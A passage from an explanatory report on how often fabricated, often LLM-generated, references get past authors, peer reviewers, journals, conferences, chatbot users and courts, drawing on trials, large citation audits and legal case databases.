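| Third, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

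Training helped reviewers find nearly one more error on the second paper, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. On the third paper, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's earlier performance and for multiple comparisons. Around four in five trained reviewers thought the training would improve their reviews, but neither group's gain in overall review quality reached the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful difference.

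Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to April 2022, reports that training raises the average number of errors reviewers find from 2.7 to 3.25 out of nine. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers and match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they are not independent confirmation. Cochrane also found that, in two trials with 421 manuscripts, emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their research. A journal therefore can't assume that reviewers told to check references will do so.

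Other tests show less precisely what reviewers missed. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, the journal *Science* sent a deliberately flawed paper to open-access journals, and most accepted it. PLOS ONE reviewed it rigorously and was the only journal to raise its potential ethical problems, so the quality of checking varies between journals. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a test in which 260 readers missed 95 per cent of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

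### How far the results apply to real reviews

In the *BMJ* trial, the reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study and that their work would not affect publication. This may have made them less careful, or they may have tried harder because someone was watching. Godlee and colleagues had partly tested whether knowing about a study affects reviewers by sending their paper to one group in the usual way, without mentioning a study. Those reviewers did not perform significantly differently from the rest, but with 221 reports spread over five groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

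Some reviewers probably also stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper, so their reports understate what they noticed. But this is unlikely to be the main reason for the low catch rates, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, yet they reported fewer errors than reviewers who recommended it.

The volunteers may have been better than average. Only 48 per cent of the reviewers Schroter and colleagues considered agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. On the other hand, editors normally consult more than one reviewer, and two reviewers together will find more errors than either would alone, though not twice as many, because they tend to notice the same conspicuous ones.

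The errors in the *BMJ* trial were all methodological, which is its most important limitation as evidence about citations. Later tests have often used the same kinds of error. For example, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial in which each manuscript contained ten planted errors, all in statistics and research methods. A catch rate of 30 per cent for such errors could overstate or understate how often reviewers catch fabricated references.

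It could be too high because reviewers can find a flaw in the method just by reading the manuscript, but usually have to search for a fabricated reference to expose it. It could be too low because the search requires little judgement. A reviewer may read about biased randomisation without recognising it, but one who searches for a non-existent paper will usually discover that it doesn't exist. Catching fabricated references therefore depends mostly on whether reviewers search for them, and the *GhostCite* answers suggest that most don't.

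Some reviewers search the literature without being asked. In the *BMJ* trial, a few discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed the papers must therefore be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder for errors.

### Manuscripts with fabricated references

*Exploring ChatGPT's abilities in medical article writing and peer review* describes the closest thing to a test with planted false references. Thirty emergency medicine professionals, with an average of 11 years in the field, reviewed case reports written by ChatGPT. In these reports, 65 per cent of the references did not exist. The fake references had titles that suited the subject, but their DOIs led to papers on unrelated topics. A third of the reviewers still rated the references as good.

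The reviewers thought better of the references than of the medical cases, which only 7 per cent rated as good. A low rating for the references doesn't show that a reviewer noticed the fabrications, because the reviewer could have objected instead to the age of the genuine references, most of which were more than ten years old. The third who approved provide better evidence, because they either did not check the references or checked too few to notice a problem that affected most of the list.

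Even so, these results are weak evidence of how often reviewers catch fabricated references. The sample was small, and the ratings applied to the reference list as a whole. A test designed to measure this would add a few fabricated references to an otherwise sound manuscript and record which ones each reviewer reported.

References can help reviewers who already suspect that a paper is AI-generated. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, 13 specialists tried to tell papers by ChatGPT from papers by people. On two of the three topics, four specialists recognised the AI-generated abstract, and nine did after they had also seen the introduction and references. The experiment can't separate the effect of the references from that of the introduction. The specialists also knew that they were looking for AI-generated text, a warning that ordinary reviewers don't get. Gantwerker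 (2025) describes another study, in which 78.6 per cent of reviewers did not realise that a manuscript was AI-generated.

### Whether reviewers should check references

Many reviewers would say that their job is to judge the argument and that authors are responsible for their own references. Of the 94 *GhostCite* respondents, 86 said authors are primarily responsible for verifying references, and only three said reviewers are. Still, 81 of the 94 agreed that an accurate bibliography matters as much as accurate experimental results.

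This is a sensible division of labour. The author knows where each claim came from, software can do much of the work of checking that sources exist, and few people besides specialists can tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The *BMJ* trial also suggests that reviewers are better at deciding whether a paper should be published than at listing its errors. Untrained reviewers found, on average, only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, but 76 per cent of them recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right decision.

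A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one or two serious flaws and missing the rest. But if an otherwise sound paper contains one fabricated reference, that reference will be published unless someone catches it. Reviewers also can't entirely separate an argument from its sources. If a paper proposes a higher dose of a drug because three earlier trials found it safe, a reviewer who hasn't looked at those trials is taking part of the argument on trust.

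So it may be reasonable for reviewers not to check references, but then readers can't assume that peer review has checked them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* finds that review at computational linguistics conferences filters out papers with such citations to some extent, though the reviewers may have rejected them for other faults without noticing the references.

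## How many fabricated references pass review and publication

Since 2024, authors who rely on LLMs have unintentionally tested the existing checks by submitting manuscripts with fabricated references. A carefully written paper should almost never cite a work that doesn't exist, so each fabricated reference that reaches print has usually got past the author, any co-authors, the reviewers and the editor. Researchers can count the published ones fairly easily. To work out what share was caught, they also need the manuscripts from before review. Some of these are available as preprints, which authors post online before a journal accepts the paper.

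### Counting references that match nothing

The largest count so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers are preprints from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences), and peer-reviewed papers from PubMed Central, a free biomedical archive.

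Software searched two large databases for each reference's title, allowing for small differences in wording. A language model then removed references to news stories, government reports and other non-academic works, and corrected titles where the software had picked out something else, such as the journal's name. The team looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

Not every unmatched reference is fabricated. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a small and fairly steady share of references already matched nothing. The team treats that share as background and attributes only the excess to LLMs:

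estimated fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share in November 2022

If 0.2 per cent of references matched nothing in 2022 and 0.6 per cent match nothing now, the estimated fabricated share is the difference, 0.4 per cent. By that estimate, two in three unmatched references are fabricated, but the method can't identify which ones. The full calculation also adjusts for the journals and conferences that authors cite, so that an increase in citations to obscure journals isn't mistaken for a rise in fabrication.

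This method gives an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references added to the four collections in 2025. The figure is less precise than it looks, because the team projected the last months of the year from an exponential curve fitted to the earlier ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) lists the rates for that year as 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which is still only about one reference in 50.

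The rise began in mid-2024 and was steeper in arXiv subfields where more of the writing appeared to come from AI. Papers by a single author or a small team had much higher rates than papers by large teams. Co-authors may be catching some fabrications, or people who write alone may rely more on AI.

Databases take time to list new works, so the unmatched rate for recent papers could rise even if no references were fabricated. To test for this, eight students searched by hand, without LLM tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the estimated share of fabricated references fell within the margin of error of the students' results, but the samples were so small that these margins are 15 to 20 percentage points wide.

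The method also misses some fabrications. It treats a reference as real if Google Scholar lists the work with at least three citations, even when the work itself cannot be found. Williamson's phantom article on education governance, which has 43 citations, would pass. The count is therefore most likely to miss the fabrications that have spread furthest.

Studies can also overcount fabrications, and by far larger margins. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17 per cent of citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs led nowhere. After a reader's question, its author re-examined the data, and the corrected version of November 2026 puts the fabrication rate at 0.14 per cent, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original software had read the papers as PDFs, where a lost space could join a DOI to the text after it. The resulting DOI did not resolve,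 so the software classed it as invented. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers from which it had failed to extract any references.

The corrected rate is lower than the 0.39 per cent that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives for arXiv, but fifty papers are too few to establish whether the true rate is lower. The stated margin of error (0.08 to 0.25 per cent) excludes the higher figure, but it assumes that references are independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. One more paper with seven fabrications, as the worst one had, would raise the rate to 0.22 per cent.

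### What gets through moderation and journal review

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8 per cent of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv get through moderation. The estimate draws on 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. These contain about a million references, while the study's accepted papers, which cover a somewhat longer period, contain 44 million. The rejected submissions hold about a fifth of the fabricated references, though only a few per cent of all references.

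arXiv's moderation evidently removes the kind of paper that contains fabricated references, but it is a weak test of whether people notice them, because arXiv doesn't carry out full peer review. A moderator may reject a paper after seeing something odd in the title or abstract, and software flags some submissions for features such as an unusual bibliography. arXiv probably kept out many fabricated references without anyone noticing them, by rejecting the papers for other reasons.

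Journal review is a better test of whether fabricated references are caught before publication. Of 261,928 preprints on bioRxiv, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference. Journals and conferences had published 3,992 of these by December 2025, and 2,241 of the published versions were in PubMed Central under a suitable licence. The team compared the reference lists of those 2,241 papers before and after publication and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

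Journals may catch more than 14.7 per cent of fabricated references, because that figure leaves out rejected papers. If a reviewer spots an invented source and the editor turns the paper down, the check has worked, but the paper never enters the sample. Only 43 per cent of the 9,245 preprints had been published. In the extreme case that journals had rejected all the others because of their references, and that these contained fabrications at the same rate, only 37 per cent of all the fabrications (43 per cent of 85.3 per cent) would have reached print. The true figure must be well above that, since some of the unpublished preprints were still under review, some had been rejected for their science and some may never have been submitted to a journal. Comparing the publication rate with that of preprints whose references all matched would narrow the range.

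The removals may also overstate what people noticed. Authors cut paragraphs, meet word limits and swap older sources for newer ones when they revise, and a fabricated reference can disappear along with the genuine ones around it. If authors drop a share *d* of their references for such reasons, and someone notices a share *c* of the fabrications, the share that survives is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *c*) = 0.853

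If authors routinely drop no references (*d* = 0), *c* is 14.7 per cent. If they routinely drop one in ten, *c* falls to about 5 per cent. The data also don't show who noticed the fabrications. It could have been a reviewer, a copy editor or an author who finally looked for the paper.

The preprints' unmatched references also include real works that the databases missed. Journals have no reason to remove these, so counting the unmatched references that survive would overstate how often fabricated ones get through. To correct for this, the team gave each unmatched reference a probability of being fabricated, based on when the preprint appeared, and estimated how survival changes as that probability rises. The 85.3 per cent figure therefore comes from a statistical model, and it would be wrong if journals had changed how they handle obscure but genuine references over the same period.

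The comparison also leaves out fabrications that authors add during review. Reviewers often ask for more citations, and an author in a hurry may ask an LLM to supply them.

Even with these reservations, published papers have usually kept their fabricated references. A journal's standing made a clear difference only at the extremes. The fabrication rate was markedly lower in the tenth of biomedical journals with the most highly cited papers, and markedly higher in the bottom tenth. In the journals between them, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no clear trend.

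### Why the audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406, a swapped-digit error of the kind Simkin and Roychowdhury counted.

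The trend matches that in the larger study. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Topaz and colleagues also place the sharpest rise in mid-2024. They note that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, so papers written with the new LLMs would have started to appear around then.

Two estimates of the share of references that are fabricated differ by a factor of about twenty. According to CIDRAP, the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. The software checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013 per cent of the references it checked were found to be fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* puts the rate in the same archive at 0.27 per cent for 2025.

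Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. Topaz and colleagues looked up the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match, the software searched for the cited title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases, and classed the reference as fabricated if it found nothing. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) says a reference needed a PubMed identifier to be included, while Badalova and Mayr say a DOI was also enough.

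A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried the identifier of a different work. An LLM may have supplied that identifier, or, as a commenter on Retraction Watch suggests, a publisher's software may have attached the nearest match. The audit left out 28.5 million references without a usable identifier, 23 per cent of the total, and these probably include most of the fabricated references.

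Both audits could therefore be roughly right. If 0.27 per cent of all references are fabricated, but only about 0.01 per cent of those with an identifier are, then a little over 1 per cent of those without one must be. That is plausible, because nearly all clumsily fabricated references lack an identifier. The same commenter found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for reference lists in which "Doe J" and "Smith J" appear as co-authors. One of them, in a materials science journal that PubMed doesn't index, had at least nine references that looked invented.

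The audit was also cautious. In a test on 500 records, 91 per cent of the references its software called fabricated really were, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 are genuine. The audit did not measure how many fabrications the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too few details of its methods. The total is best read as a minimum, and it is less informative than the twelvefold rise.

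Careless use of AI may not explain all of these references. In one 2025 paper on a method of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented, each fitted to the topic and attributed to real urologists. In another case, two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total, a pattern that suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts. But 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. The rate of fabrication was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers. This is worrying because later authors reach the evidence through reviews, as Greenberg's study of muscle disease showed.

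At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. "Most people assume someone is checking, but actual action remains very rare," Topaz told ThePrint. Most of the publishers had probably never heard about the fake references, and many of the papers were less than a year old, so the figure doesn't mean that publishers had decided to do nothing. It does suggest that readers, the last people who could catch a problem, had rarely noticed one and persuaded a publisher to act.

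Fabricated references that stay in print also add records to Google Scholar for works that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* measured the share of cited titles that appear there only because other papers cite them. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections, though some of these titles are real works that are hard to find online.

### Fabricated references at computing conferences

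Computing researchers publish mainly through conferences, which review thousands of papers in a few weeks. They ought to be unusually alert to fabricated references, since many of them build or study the systems that produce them. In January 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated citations that the company's staff confirmed by hand. They appeared in 53 papers, or 1.1 per cent of those scanned. GPTZero sells the software that found them, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can look up the entries in its published list.

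*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* sorts the 100 fabricated references by type. In 66, the main fault was that the reference matched no real work, and 27 mixed real details with invented ones. Four had a working link to an unrelated paper, which would reassure a reviewer who clicked without reading the paper's title. The split is approximate, because one person did all the sorting and it is hard to tell a distorted reference to a real paper from a pure invention.

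Anyone who read the reference lists attentively should have noticed some of these fabrications without searching for the sources. One entry listed the authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another listed "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the link would follow. These entries passed review, which suggests that the three to five reviewers of each paper skimmed or skipped the reference list, as most reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey said they do.

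The NeurIPS board says it told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. The instruction evidently did not keep all of them out, but nobody has said how many fabricated references reviewers flagged, so the share they caught is unknown. Authors also revise their papers after acceptance, so some of the 100 may have been added after review.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report a much higher rate. They checked final versions of papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and from USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Usually less than 1 per cent of references failed the check. But papers have many references, and in 2025 about one paper in twenty at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two likely fabrications. Some had five or more, and award-winning papers were among those affected.

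For NeurIPS, this is over four times GPTZero's figure, even though GPTZero counted any paper with at least one fabrication. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since Russinovich and colleagues ignore wrong years and venues but count a real paper cited with a substantially wrong author list. False alarms may also contribute. When Badalova and Mayr tried the same tool, RefChecker, on 104 references they had verified by hand, it detected 32 of the 33 faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Their test overstates the problem for the published rates, because it counted warnings about any bibliographic detail, while the conference study checked doubtful cases with a further web search. Still, the fabrications in that study were "likely" rather than confirmed, and the true rate for NeurIPS probably lies between the two estimates.

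*HalluCitation Matters* compares 2024 with 2025, using 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious citation, and the researchers then searched for the cited works by hand. They found fabricated citations in 295 of these papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7 per cent of papers were affected. The study concentrated on citations that mention arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, so it will have missed fabricated citations attributed to other publications.

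In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the entries that looked suspicious were ordinary errors or harmless variants.

| Source | Papers | Share with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | about 5% with two or more |
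| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three linguistics conferences, 2024 | 0.3% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three linguistics conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026 (computing education) | 2.3% |

All of these figures describe papers that had passed review. For the linguistics conferences, there is also some evidence about papers before review, because about a sixth to a quarter of authors let the organisers publish their submissions. In the reviewing round linked to EMNLP 2025, 24.3 per cent of the public submissions contained a suspicious citation, compared with 18.8 per cent of the papers the conference published. *HalluCitation Matters* concludes from such gaps that review filters out some affected papers.

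In the same tables, the gap for EMNLP 2024 was wider, at 29.4 per cent of submissions against 15.0 per cent of published papers, although only 11 published papers that year had a confirmed fabrication. If review were removing fabricated references, the gap should have grown as fabrications became common, but it shrank. The gap probably exists because weaker papers have untidier reference lists, which set off more false alarms, and reviewers reject weaker papers.

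In 2026 ACL required authors to verify every citation. Reviewers found many references to works that didn't exist, and the organisers rejected those submissions without further review. Just before publication, the organisers ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers and had senior researchers confirm each suspicious case. This process found fabricated references in more than 100 further papers, according to ACL's statement.

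This is better evidence than the NeurIPS case that reviewers can catch fabrications when a conference makes them a reason for rejection, but it is also evidence that they miss many. The statement doesn't give the number of submissions the reviewers caught, so the catch rate could be high or low. It would be about half if they caught 100 and about nine in ten if they caught 900. As at NeurIPS, some authors may have added the fabrications after review.

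### How much one invented reference matters

After GPTZero's report, the NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that even if 1.1 per cent of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". Its innocent example was an author who describes a paper to an LLM and asks for a formatted reference. A statistics blog hosted by Columbia University soon replied with a post whose sarcastic title begins *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). The title presents the board's statement as an admission that the field's papers don't matter enough for false references to be a serious fault. The post also raises the question of what readers can conclude about the rest of a paper from one such reference.

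The board is right on the narrow point that a theorem or an experiment on image recognition doesn't become false because one of 50 references is invented. Its example also makes the same point as Felten's objection to the misprint studies, that an author may have read a real paper and then let someone or something else write the reference. That explanation fits the 27 NeurIPS citations that mix real and invented details better than the 66 with no recognisable original, though a vague enough request could produce either kind.

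But the example helps NeurIPS less than it seems to. Even an author who had read the right paper would have failed to look at the entry the LLM produced, and may have failed to look at LLM-written code or prose too. Nobody has measured how likely that is. One could compare the rate of other errors in papers with and without fabricated references. Until someone does, a fabricated reference is little more than a reason to read the rest of the paper more carefully.

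Medical editors are as divided as computer scientists. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this would frighten other authors into checking their references. David Resnik, a specialist in research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on the citation's role in the paper. Topaz agrees, and considers a correction more proportionate when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

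Organisations also penalise fabricated references very differently. *HalluCitation Matters* argues against punishing authors after acceptance, because a fabricated reference may have come from a contaminated database and the reviewers accepted the paper for its substance. Later that year, ACL rejected all of the 100 or more accepted papers in which it had found fabrications, and required them to go through the normal resubmission process. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked LLM output, including invented sources.

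Automatically retracting articles for fabricated references is hard to reconcile with how journals treat other bad citations. In a major quotation error, the cited paper exists but doesn't support the claim, so the reader has no more evidence than if the paper didn't exist. Journals don't retract articles for that, and if they did, they would have to retract much of the medical literature. But an invented source is a better sign of carelessness, even when it does no more harm, because it can't be explained as an honest misreading, as a quotation error can.

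Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that a paper's argument depends on from those that are incidental. He thinks AI's inaccurate or biased use of real sources is a more important problem than invented works, and harder to detect. Data from before LLMs support his view. Auditors found major errors in 8 per cent of medical quotations, about thirty times the 0.27 per cent of references that were fabricated in 2025, so a journal that removed every invented work would still print nearly all of its unsupported citations.

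## How people handle sources and advice supplied by AI

When an LLM invents a reference, the user has the first chance to notice. Published papers show only the invented references that no one caught, so researchers have begun to observe people using AI. Some log whether users open the sources a chatbot cites, and others plant errors in its advice.

### Clicks on a chatbot's references

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded what 12 undergraduates did with the links that chatbots attach to their answers. The students asked nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers told the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention the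 references. They logged each click on a reference and each hover over one, which brings up a preview on most of the systems.

The rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25 per cent on all nine systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a five-point scale. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when using Qwen, a Chinese system whose references Ouyang and Narechania had rated the least accurate of the nine.

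Ouyang and Narechania don't specify whether the rates are shares of references or shares of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in their tests, so if students clicked on 12 per cent of references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they clicked on any references in just 12 per cent of answers, they took the other 88 per cent on trust. Either way, they left most of the references unopened.

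Twelve students at one university are too few to give a reliable rate for anyone else, and they had nothing at stake in getting the answers right. Some presumably already knew why leaves change colour, so they had less need to check that answer. Students could also read the name of a website beside an answer without moving the cursor, so the log doesn't record all the attention they paid to sources. But they had been told to judge accuracy, which gave them more reason to check than most people have when they ask a chatbot a question.

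Click rates also exclude people who check an answer elsewhere. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. The most common way to verify an answer was to look for more information online, and the second was to review the chatbot's own sources. The team also conducted eight interviews and a large experiment. Several of its members worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

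Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always verify AI answers, 39 said they never do, and the rest said they check some of the time. In the *GhostCite* survey, 65 of 75 researchers said they always verify references from AI tools. Researchers have more at stake in a reference than most people have in a chatbot's answer, but a gap this wide is another reason to doubt the researchers' answers.

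Warren and colleagues note that few larger studies measure what people do rather than what they report. The companies that run chatbots could measure how often people click on sources far more precisely from their own logs.

### What a list of sources does to trust

In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers were to water the plant every day, to find acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, or to start labetalol at five times the usual dose.

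Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers received an average rating of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63, a statistically significant but very small difference. A randomly chosen person who had seen a correct answer would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who had seen a wrong one only about 55 per cent of the time. In the earlier survey, 95 per cent of respondents had said they were at least somewhat confident they could judge whether an AI answer is accurate.

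Most of the screenshots also carried a *factuality indicator*, meant to help users judge the answer. This was, for example, a label such as "high confidence", a percentage, a row of source icons, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Warren and colleagues assigned high or low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. People who saw a confidence indicator rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. The confidence level therefore changed people's ratings by as much as the answer's actual correctness did. None of the indicators made people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

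Source icons made little difference. Answers with icons alone got the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but this was not reliably higher than the rating for any other format, including answers with no indicator. People trusted answers with icons slightly more than answers with a percentage. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust, and they trusted correct answers far more than wrong ones.

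The experiment used screenshots, so nobody could click on a source, and it measured only the effect of seeing that sources exist. That is still informative because the students in Hong Kong seldom opened their sources, and an unopened source can affect trust only by its presence. One interviewee said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, and saw no need to check it again.

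The same interviewees said they valued sources and wanted more of them, but also that they would skip checking them when in a hurry. Several had followed links to pages that did not exist. Opening sources seems to help. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on an AI system's answer, though they still relied on it too much. Providing sources also made people in the experiment more confident in their own answers.

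### Physicians who received wrong advice

Most people who saw the wrong dose of labetalol probably could not have known it was wrong. Physicians should be better at spotting errors in medical advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

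Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult conventional reference works and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, Qazi and colleagues had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

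Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to then scored the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps that the participant proposed. Qazi and colleagues also recorded how often the participant's first choice of diagnosis was right:

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
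|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss in the flawed cases would be twice as large. Physicians given the flawed advice would then have made the correct first choice in about 62 per cent of those cases, or 54 per cent using the adjusted difference, compared with about 90 per cent among those given sound advice.

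About 30 per cent of them did not consult ChatGPT and so avoided the errors. The averages therefore probably understate the harm to those who did consult it.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, which probably explains much of it. But in the flawed cases, physicians received bad advice and also lacked the good advice that the other group had, and the trial can't separate these two effects. A physician who spotted the error and ignored the advice would have had to work out the diagnosis unaided, and might still have got it wrong. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the 14-point loss came from lacking good advice, and whether physicians with partly wrong advice do worse than physicians with none.

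Medical knowledge and 20 hours of instruction about AI were together not enough to make the physicians in the trial reliably reject bad advice, even when they were free to leave it unread. This doesn't show that the training failed, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group to compare them with.

Whether the effect is as large in a clinic is another matter. A physician with a real patient can repeat the examination, order a test or ask a colleague, and a wrong diagnosis has consequences that may sharpen attention. But a busy clinic has its own pressures, and half the cases in a clinic won't come with planted errors. When advice is nearly always right, people have less reason to stay alert for the exception. With 22 physicians in each group, six written cases and one model that developers have long since surpassed, the trial is good evidence that the effect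 exists and poor evidence of its size elsewhere. (A later trial tested a nudge intended to reduce it.)

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier judgments much as scholars cite papers, and a judge can look each one up. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

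Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material made up by AI. It held 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). To be included, a decision must normally find, or at least imply, that someone relied on such material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, so the two totals are not directly comparable. It reached 100 for the United Kingdom alone in October.

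Hicks notes that most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer. Of 50 consecutive entries from 4 to 17 November 2025, 29 involved people representing themselves and 19 involved lawyers. In the other two, a German court reduced an expert witness's fee to nothing because the expert had submitted fabricated material, and Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had used false quotations. Fewer than half of the entries in the database are therefore evidence of professional carelessness.

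Top lawyers appear in such cases too. One case in April 2026 involved Sullivan & Cromwell, among the most prestigious law firms in New York.

Some filings contained false citations even though the people who wrote them had started from real sources. In a Kentucky case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer said they had first researched relevant cases, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The filing still cited fabricated cases and misrepresented others. Corrections can also contain fabrications. A man suing a bank in Indiana asked for permission to submit a "Case Law Verification Index" that contained further fabrications. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, reports that lawyers for an American campaign group had to correct a brief with fake cases in 2026, and that the corrected brief contained more of them.

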